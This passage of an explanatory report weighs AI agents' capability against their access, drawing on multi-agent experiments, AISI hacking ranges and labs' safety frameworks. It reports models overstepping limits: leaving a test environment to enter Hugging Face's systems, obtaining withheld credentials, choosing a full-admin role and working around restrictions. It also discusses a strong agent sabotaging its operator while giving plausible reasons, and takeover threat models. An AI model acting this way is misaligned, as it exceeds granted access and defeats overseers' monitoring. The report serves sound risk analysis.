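Ullah and colleagues tested the stronger model in the auction only at high authority, with four intruders and perfect communication. The table shows the number of breaches in 30 episodes under those conditions.

| | Low authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | 7 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Stronger model | Not run | 7 of 30 |

The stronger model with high authority did as well as the cheaper model with low authority, but with so few episodes, the true difference could be as large as 24 percentage points in either direction.

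Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. At high authority, using the stronger model prevented 16 breaches. At low authority, it could have prevented at most 7, because only 7 occurred with the weaker model. So unless chance has badly distorted these counts, the choice of model mattered more at high authority, whatever the missing result would have been.

The missing result would show whether high authority also made the stronger model worse. Three possibilities are:

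| Breaches with the stronger model at low authority | Effect of giving it high authority |
|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | Breaches more than triple, as with the cheaper model |
| 7 of 30 | No change |
| 15 of 30 | Breaches fall by about half |

In the first case, authority and capability would roughly multiply, as position and capability did in the marketing and payments example. In the third, the same change in authority would harm one model and help the other.

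Ullah and colleagues conclude that a model's authority should depend on its capability, and that a cheap model may be better kept at low authority. Their results support the advice about cheap models, but don't show that the stronger model gained anything from its extra authority in this version of the game. Based on the two-by-two table alone, a buyer would choose the cheaper model at low authority, since it did equally well for less money.

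There are other reasons for caution. The researchers added the comparison of high and low authority after seeing some results. High authority adds options but also excludes some of the ready-made settings available under low authority. The game also pauses until the model answers, whereas intruders in a real attack would keep going. This hides a disadvantage of the stronger model, which typically took 5.7 seconds to answer, compared with 2.0 for the cheaper one.

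### How extra authority helped and hurt

The cheaper model rarely used the power to ignore an intruder, which looks like the most dangerous part of high authority. It set the multiplier to zero only 135 times out of 6,276. The larger problem was probably that, once it knew of one intruder, it gave watching and scouting less weight than low authority would have allowed. Intruders then went unseen for 54% of their time in play, compared with 40% at low authority. The stronger model gave watching and scouting extra weight before the first sighting, and intruders went unseen for 39% of the time.

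The power to ignore objects became useful when the researchers added birds and civilian drones, because a defender that hits one is out of action. They gave the models a picture of each object and ran five episodes with each team. In another test, they replaced the intruders' usual pictures with pictures of drones made from stuffed birds. Finally, they added one sentence to the defenders' instructions, warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds.

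| Intruders destroyed (of 20) | Undisguised | Disguised | Disguised, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model, low authority | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheaper model, high authority | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Stronger model, high authority | 20 | 4 | 14 |

Without the disguise, the stronger model ignored nearly all the birds and civilian drones and lost no defenders to them. The cheaper model lost four defenders at low authority and three at high authority. It rarely recognised the civilian drones as harmless, so the authority to ignore them helped it little.

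The disguise wiped out the stronger model's lead in intruders destroyed. The model ignored real intruders in 59% of its answers, up from 1%. Its skill at recognising birds was a good reason to let it decide what to ignore, and the disguise worked by misleading it in that decision. But it was also the only model that the warning helped much. Five episodes per team are too few for precise estimates, though a fall from 20 to 4 is hard to dismiss.

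### The two models as commander

In another version of the game, one defender's model acts as commander and assigns tasks to the whole team, much as the hub of a star controls the leaves. Ullah and colleagues tried both models as commander, both when reports were accurate and when one of the other defenders misreported an intruder's position.

| Breaches (of 60 episodes) | Accurate reports | False reports |
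|---|---|---|
| Cheaper commander | 15 | 22 |
| Stronger commander | 8 | 4 |

The stronger commander's breach rate was 12 percentage points lower with accurate reports and 30 points lower with false ones. The first difference could be due to chance (its 95% confidence interval runs from 26 points lower to 3 points higher), but the second is much clearer.

The experiment tested both commanders with and without false reports, so the interaction can be calculated. With false reports, breaches rose by 7 under the cheaper commander and fell from 8 to 4 under the stronger one. The change under the stronger commander was therefore lower by 11 breaches in 60 episodes, or 18 percentage points, with an interval from 38 points lower to 1 point higher. This is weak evidence that the stronger commander may cope better with bad information. False reports have no obvious way of helping it, so its fall in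 breaches is probably luck.

This comparison keeps the commander's place fixed and changes only its model, so it can't show how much the same upgrade would have achieved elsewhere in the team.

### Moving strong agents to the hubs

An experimenter can also keep the same set of models and move them between positions in the network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a colouring puzzle in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. Each agent chooses a colour and tries to differ from every agent it is linked to. A conflict is a link between two agents with the same colour.

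Each network had two agents with 7 billion parameters, and the rest had 1.5 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The researchers put the two larger agents in either the positions with the most links or those with the fewest. Putting them in the positions with the most links left an average of 1.5 fewer conflicts in networks of 8 agents and 10.6 fewer in networks of 50.

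Liu and colleagues say the advantage grows with scale, but larger networks also have more links on which conflicts can occur. Each agent added to these networks forms two links, so there are roughly twice as many links as agents.

| Agents | Links (approximate) | Conflicts avoided by putting strong agents at hubs | Share of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 16 | 28 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 50 | 96 | 10.6 | 11% |

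The advantage, measured as a share of links, was no larger with 50 agents than with 8. It still persisted, which is notable because the two strong agents made up a quarter of the smallest network but only 4% of the largest.

The placement advantage measures the interaction between capability and place. Suppose that upgrading two weak agents prevents 8 conflicts if they are at hubs and 2 if they are at the edge. Moving the strong agents from the edge to the hubs then prevents 6 more conflicts, which is the difference between the two effects of upgrading. A placement experiment measures only this difference, not the two effects themselves, so it can't show whether upgrading the agents at the edge would have been worthwhile.

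If the advantage comes from hubs, it should shrink in a network without prominent ones. The researchers tested this with "small-world" networks, in which agents have similar numbers of links. With 16 agents, the hub placement produced only 2.2 fewer conflicts than the edge placement, and with 32 agents it produced 2.9 more. They call the reversal suggestive because they didn't record the results of individual runs and so can't check whether it was due to chance.

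The advantage was also inconsistent when agents worked on a coding project. Putting the strong agent at the hub helped in one set of runs and hurt about as much in another. The project's parts were scored independently, so a stronger agent at the hub had little opportunity to improve the other agents' work.

### Who can be heard and who is attended to

Liu and colleagues also distinguish between the agents whose messages can reach another agent and those that influence it. A model can take in only so much text at once, and some messages may never enter its prompt. A map of who can message whom may therefore greatly overstate how many sources shape an agent's decision.

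In their model, each possible source *j* has a score *s*<sub>ij</sub> for reader *i*. The score is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's standing in the network, which they calculate with a version of Bonacich's centrality. The share of the reader's attention that goes to source *j* is

*C*<sub>ij</sub> = *s*<sub>ij</sub><sup>1/β</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *s*<sub>ik</sub><sup>1/β</sup>

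The number β sets how widely attention spreads. Suppose a reader has three sources with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Source | Score | Share if β = 0.1 | Share if β = 1 | Share if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.6 | 99.9% | 60% | 36% |
| Second agent | 0.3 | 0.1% | 30% | 34% |
| Third agent | 0.1 | 0.0% | 10% | 30% |

In the experiments, a program added sources to the reader's prompt, starting with the largest share, until they covered 90% of the total. With the same links, the reader in this example would see only the hub's message when β is 0.1, two messages when β is 1, and all three when β is 10. Because the program chooses the messages, β describes the agent's position, not the model's ability to concentrate.

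Eight copies of one model each held different clues to a problem, and the hub insisted on a wrong answer. The groups were right 8% of the time with β at 0.1 and 73% of the time with β at 10. At the lower setting, attention was so narrow that the other agents never saw the clues that contradicted the hub.

Without the stubborn hub, the effect of hearing more agents depended on the model. Widening attention in the same way raised accuracy from 58% to 72% with Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 55% to 33% with Llama 3.1 8B. The two models are similar in size, but Liu and colleagues consider Llama the weaker reasoner on this task and suggest that the extra messages hurt it.

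### Does the best model belong in the middle?

Most of the other tests also favour putting the more capable model at the centre. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) had networks of 100 agents answer questions about books, news stories and recently changed Wikipedia articles. They moved a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model between well-connected and marginal places. More agents reached the right answer when the larger model had the well-connected places.

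In a separate test, Jain and colleagues kept the model the same and moved the documents that contained the correct answer. Giving them to well-connected agents increased the number of right answers, while giving them to marginal agents changed little. A well-connected agent can therefore mislead a network by reasoning badly or by reading the wrong document, and a better model may not fix the second problem.

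A strong agent at the edge may not be able to make up for a weak hub. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups with a hub and two opposing branches. The hub was more accurate when it used a stronger model, even if a branch used one that was stronger still.

Whether an orchestrator reasons before acting can matter more than its size. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports how teams with different orchestrators and sub-agents scored on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. When an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters reasoned step by step before acting, the team scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Without this reasoning, the size of the sub-agents mattered more, and scores ranged from 7.9 to 13.3. Turning on reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator helped more than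 replacing it with a 32-billion-parameter one.

One test suggests that the choice of models can matter more than their arrangement. *Consilience* (2026) describes four-agent groups in which each agent holds part of the information needed to solve a problem. With one coordination method, accuracy ranged from 83% to 93% as the same mixed set of models rotated through the four places. Some groups with several small models reached only 59% with the same method. These ranges depend on which models the researchers mixed, since arrangement would presumably have mattered even less if the rotated models had been nearly identical.

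In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the agents' places. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents instead formed their own patterns of communication, and those with stronger models usually became more central. But instructions could reverse this. For example, agents told to act as explainers or proponents tended to become central even when they had weaker models than the agents they worked with. An organization that lets its agents choose whom to consult may therefore have a strong model at the centre, or a weaker one that was instructed to play a prominent role.

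### If the strong agent is on the wrong side

These comparisons mainly measure how well a team does its job. They provide evidence about mistakes and, through the false reports and disguises, about deception by others. None compares a weak agent with a strong one when each is working against its own operator. In that case, putting the strongest model at the centre could be the worst choice.

If a defender with high authority wanted to let an intruder through, a weak model might ignore every intruder, which an operator would soon notice. A strong model could ignore only the intruder that mattered and give a plausible reason. In the game with four intruders, the stronger model at high authority left known intruders unpursued 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the cheaper model at low authority, yet both had the same number of breaches. An operator who saw an unpursued intruder would struggle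 to tell good judgment from sabotage.

The commander results can illustrate how likely this possibility would have to be to change which commander is better. With accurate reports, the cheaper commander had breaches in 25% of episodes and the stronger one in 13%. If the cheaper commander is always loyal, and intruders always get through when the stronger one secretly helps them, the stronger one is still the better choice as long as its chance of helping them is below about 13%.

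However, sabotage in an organization could do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, because a saboteur can choose the most damaging moment. If it does 100 times as much harm, the stronger commander is worth using only if its chance of disloyalty is below about 0.1%. Sixty episodes with a loyal commander can't establish that the chance is that low.

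## Models that start with little access

The hubs and commanders in those experiments kept the positions researchers had given them, but a capable agent in a real organization might not. If it can get around the limits on its access and work its way from a minor account to an administrator's, its eventual position depends on its skill. This is the strongest argument that capability matters more than position. An agent can also gain access without breaking any rule, because people tend to trust software that works well.

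### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get from one end to the other. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a model that gets stuck still earns a score.

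Every model starts at the same point, with a connection to the network and little else. AISI placed weaknesses along the route, so there is always a way through. Nobody defends the network, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Because only the model and its computing budget vary, the test isolates capability unusually well.

Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The first two rows of the table come from their work. The others come from two later AISI reports, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

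| Model | Budget (tokens) | Average steps (of 32) | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |

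With only ten runs each, the difference between three and six could be due to chance. But the later version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Counting steps overstates how far the early models got. The best run in the study by Folkerts and colleagues completed 22 of the 32 steps, which they equated to about 6 of the 14 hours they then thought an expert would need. By that estimate, an expert would need 8 hours for the last ten steps, or 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes each for the first 22.

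Skill matters more on longer routes, as it does in a permission graph, and 32 steps is a very long route. If a single failure ended the run, a model that succeeded at 80% of steps would finish less than once in 1,000 runs. At 96% it would finish about 27% of the time, and at 98% about 52%. Real models can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain how models could go from never finishing to finishing regularly within a few months.

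### What a larger budget buys

AISI found that a model's success rate on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 gained about six steps when its budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If each further tenfold increase added six more, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 900 million tokens to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so matching Mythos Preview would have cost nearly $800. This rough estimate is probably too low because the later steps are harder.

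Whoever runs a model sets its computing budget, which is separate from both the model's skill and its permissions. A firm can cap what its own agent spends on computing, much as it caps the agent's payments, but an outsider who has broken in with another model can spend as much as they like. Folkerts and colleagues note that the operator needs no particular technical skill to benefit from a larger budget.

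AISI found that tests with a fixed token budget can understate what models can do, especially newer ones. A comparison at 10 million tokens may therefore make the gap between an old model and a new one look smaller than it would be for an attacker who can pay for more.

### A network with no planted way in

The results on The Last Ones could still reflect the models' position rather than their capability, because the network was built to let an intruder through. AISI wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported tests of models on simulated networks whose machines had some defences. The models completed a fair share of the attacks, but their results varied widely from run to run, and they left warning signs.

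AISI's next network, Zero Energy, was much harder. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Its protections include separate account systems for corporate staff, management and research, a dedicated administrator workstation and automated protection on the machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI did not deliberately build in an attack path. The models started with a network connection and no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

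AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The times and costs are medians.

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, did not succeed, though AISI thinks it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, it contrasts sharply with the Astra models, which got in by doing original security research, something AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

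A setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They could reach internal systems from the beginning, as if an attacker already had a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, and if so, the foothold was not enough for a weaker model. Nobody tested the Astra models without it, so we don't know whether they needed it. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Running a weaker and a stronger model from both would give the complete two-by-two comparison that the auction experiment lacked.

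Zero Energy also had no security team. A team that reviewed its alerts every morning would have had at least one chance to stop a typical GPT-6 Astra run, which took almost two days. It might have missed a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run if the attack began just after the morning review. A more capable attacker leaves people less time to intervene, even if their place in the organization hasn't changed. But the test didn't measure whether either model could avoid alerting a team that was watching.

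Other features of the test make its results hard to apply to a real company. The network had no cloud systems and no real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. The models also ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public versions, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

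### Five steps through AISI's own cloud

Simulated networks contain only the mistakes their builders put in or overlook. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026), AISI staff spent two weeks directing several models at a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same monitoring as the live platform but no real data. In one test, an agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

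One model succeeded. For less than £150 in tokens, it found a five-step route from an ordinary account to other people's data and running work. The route existed because of a mistake in how the platform kept users apart, and it didn't require the victims to do anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they had seen it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the mistake.

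All the models AISI used found something worth fixing, and the most capable ones combined several flaws to reach data they weren't allowed to see. AISI doesn't give a success rate for each model, so the size of the difference is unclear. The results also depended on the method. Models that only read the platform's source code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. The five-step route turned up when a model could test the running system, either alone or with a person approving each action.

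As with the payments agent's expected loss, no one can say how much of this result is due to the model and how much to the permissions, because it took both a mistake in the permissions and a model capable of finding it. But fixing the mistake closed the route to every model and every human intruder, while choosing a weaker model would have left it open to the next model or intruder able to find it.

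But an organization can fix only the routes it knows about. A map of the access AISI meant researchers to have would have shown the account as nearly harmless. The programs that compute reach have the same limit, because they can follow only the permissions in their records. A firm that trusts its map may therefore be relying on its agents being unable to find the routes missing from it.

Suppose a firm has ten hidden routes to its customer database. A weaker model has a 5% chance of finding each one, and a stronger model has a 50% chance.

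| Hidden routes remaining | Chance that the weaker model finds at least one | Chance that the stronger model does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Closing nine of the ten routes cuts the risk from the weaker model by a factor of eight but only halves the risk from the stronger one. Controls on position can still stop both models completely, but they have to be much closer to perfect against a capable agent. The firm can improve its chances by using a strong model to look for routes first, as AISI did. That exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens, excluding staff time.

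A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced system detected some of its more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use credentials. An agent that tried fewer things might have attracted less attention.

### The intruder's model and the firm's model

A firm could respond to these results by giving its most sensitive jobs to weaker models. That would limit what its own agents can find, but not what an outsider could find by stealing an employee's login and running a stronger model with that employee's access.

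Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict who uses their strongest models for hacking, but anyone can download and change an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, for an estimated $46 a run compared with about $85. A joint British and American test that July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, found that another Chinese model performed well below the latest closed ones. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps closed models have made since April. Still, a firm has far more control over its own permissions than over the models intruders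 will use next year.

### Getting out of a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

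This weakens the argument for capability a little, because the companies had left credentials exposed. A model that can do original security research may not need to if it can find a working key, and a much less capable model could use the same key.

All of these tests also involved models that were supposed to be hacking something. The results are good evidence about misuse by outsiders but weaker evidence about a payments agent that hasn't been told to attack anything. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did obtain credentials that Anthropic had withheld from them while they were working on ordinary tasks, so this can happen without an instruction to attack. But a success rate of 12 out of 12 in an attack exercise doesn't measure how often an agent would try to exceed the limits of its job.

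### Access that people hand over

A capable agent can also gain a better position by being useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%.

New and experienced users were using broadly similar models, so the difference suggests that users grant an agent more freedom as they get used to it, even if it hasn't improved. But people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session, and people who reach it may be using the agent for different work. Anthropic also points out that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

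The experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible when the agent is writing code, but it gives less protection against actions that do immediate damage, such as deleting a database.

The same study found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, while a typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew smoothly rather than jumping with each model release, which suggests that better models were not the whole explanation. Anthropic concluded that people were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle. An agent's influence could therefore grow a good deal without any further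 improvement in the model, because its users give it more freedom.

Some of this freedom becomes permanent. By June 2026, 49.5% of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, according to Anthropic. Nearly all of them had a rule so broad that it allowed the agent to run more or less anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most users presumably wrote these rules to avoid approving the same harmless command all day, but a rule that allows any program allows the harmful ones too. It also stays in the settings when a new model arrives. (Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, ignores the broadest rules while it is on.)

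An agent can also end up with far more access than anyone meant to grant. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. There is no sign that Claude was trying to gain power, and a broad role is often the easiest way to make something work.

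An agent that breaks into a system needs a route and the skill to follow it, so a weaker replacement might not get in. But once a firm has granted access, any model in that job can use it, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent or steals its token.

Giving models more access when they perform well can also hide how better models affect accidents. Suppose a payments agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 payments, and the firm limits each payment to $10,000. The expected loss is at most $10 per payment. A better model makes one such mistake in 10,000, so the firm raises the limit to $100,000. The expected loss from mistakes is still at most $10 per payment, and the firm's accounts may show no change from year to year. But the largest possible loss from a single payment is now ten times as high. If an outsider is just as likely to hijack the new model as the old one, the firm's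 expected loss from hijacking could also be ten times as high.

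## How safety rules weigh capability against access

A firm that gives its payments agent a better model and a higher payment limit changes both the agent's capability and its position, but most safety rules depend mainly on one of the two. The companies that develop the most advanced models have largely written rules that apply once a model can do certain dangerous things. Governments' advice to organizations that use agents mostly concerns what the agents can access.

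### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers with safety frameworks decide in advance which capabilities would be too risky without adequate safeguards. They then test new models for those capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches High capability in an area such as hacking, OpenAI won't deploy it until the risks are sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans." In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the then-unreleased Astra. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further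 precautions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which depends on access.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | None specified |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | None specified |
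| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | None specified |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Act on its own and deceive people to a moderate degree | "extensive access to sensitive assets" |

A moderately capable model that does much of a company's research could cross the last threshold, while a far stronger model that nobody relies on might not. Anthropic's suggested safeguards also address both capability and access. They include tests showing that a model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, and code review and internal restrictions that limit its opportunities.

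Crossing a threshold in Anthropic's policy has fewer consequences than it used to. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that until February 2026 the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. This gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped the commitment, arguing that less careful companies would take the lead if it paused alone. At the high-stakes threshold, it now commits to reporting on its models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring, and recommends stronger measures for the whole industry.

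Such declarations depend on judgment. That February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to report on the sabotage risk of every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

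### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure of capability as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave the *i*-th token before seeing it. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. With a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 in the first case and 1.39 in the second.

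Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He suggests that developers adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would allow looser limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

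Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites Kaplan's figures showing that GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Kaplan also warned that if developers capped only the first stage of training, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

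OpenAI's figures show that a limit on loss could have worked badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, though they were released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5, released between them, did better than both. A limit set between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, which was much more useful as an agent.

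A model has the same perplexity in a marketing job and a payments job, so the measure ignores position. The rest of OpenAI's proposal doesn't, because it ties the limits to how well people can monitor models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses a similar idea as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

The gap is the difference between what AI systems can do at time *t* and people's ability to understand, restrict and interrupt them. A developer could narrow it by improving its monitoring without changing the model. But nobody can yet calculate the gap because the two quantities have no agreed unit, and even a constant gap might already be unsafe.

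### Rules about what an agent can reach

Guidance for organizations that use agents starts with what an agent's job lets it access and do. Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, organizations should consider which data and systems an agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access. NIST, the US standards agency, has been working on how to identify agents and control what each may do. Under advice like this, an agent that handles payments needs strict limits even if its model is weak.

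The usual argument for limiting an agent's access is that the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) contrasts instructions built into an AI system, which work only if it follows them, with a short list of permitted systems, data and actions enforced from outside the agent.

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz describes, most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Seventy percent let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. An executive at the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to tighten permissions once they understand an agent better, but rarely do.

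Access rules need many organizations to act, while capability rules need only a few. If 1,000 firms use the same model and each has a 95% chance of restricting it properly, about 50 will give it too much access. A developer that withholds a dangerous model protects all 1,000 firms, but if it fails to detect the danger in testing, all of them may get the model.

### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, treats both a model's capabilities and its access to tools as possible sources of risk, along with its tendencies. A tendency to deceive users, for example, may matter more if the model can also send email and run code with little human oversight.

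However, the code's safety chapter covers only models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Capability, or a rough proxy for it, therefore determines whether the developer has to consider access. The developer also may not know which customers will give the model a bank login.

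In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the code and a California law. OpenAI (2026) says its own capability thresholds remain the foundation of its approach.

### Can limits on access hold?

In their influential essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for focusing on access. They hold that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that people can limit an AI system's power by limiting its access.

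The argument depends on two assumptions: that an agent can affect the world only through access that somebody has granted and can withhold, and that organizations will withhold access until they have good reason to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to be this cautious because a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. If they are right, a stronger model in a tightly restricted job should do little more damage than a weaker one, and the worst incidents should involve agents with broad permissions. The theft of Drift's tokens and the deletion at Amazon both fit this prediction.

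The assumption about organizations is doubtful. In the survey Zorz describes, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people adopt AI for important work much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A good record on minor tasks may also be misleading, as it was with the attacker that answered its trial questions honestly before it began to lie.

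Others reply that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever access people give it. To do so, the system would have to find a means of access that nobody has blocked, or persuade someone to grant it access, before anyone stops it. It would also need a reason to try, either its own or that of a human attacker who controls it. More resources or freedom of action would help with many goals, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

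Altman and Brockman also worry about systems with good aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." An approver can't meaningfully decide on a plan she can't understand, so her formal place in the approval chain would give her little real authority.

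If the reply is right, stronger models should gain access that nobody granted them more often than weaker models with the same permissions. Results from AISI's simulated networks support this for models instructed to attack.

Evidence from other work is weaker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found that the cases it had identified did little real-world harm. These cases show that models sometimes exceed their access without being told to attack anything, but they don't show that stronger models do so more often.

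Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether organizations can and will close hidden routes faster than models learn to find them.

### A payments agent and a read-only agent

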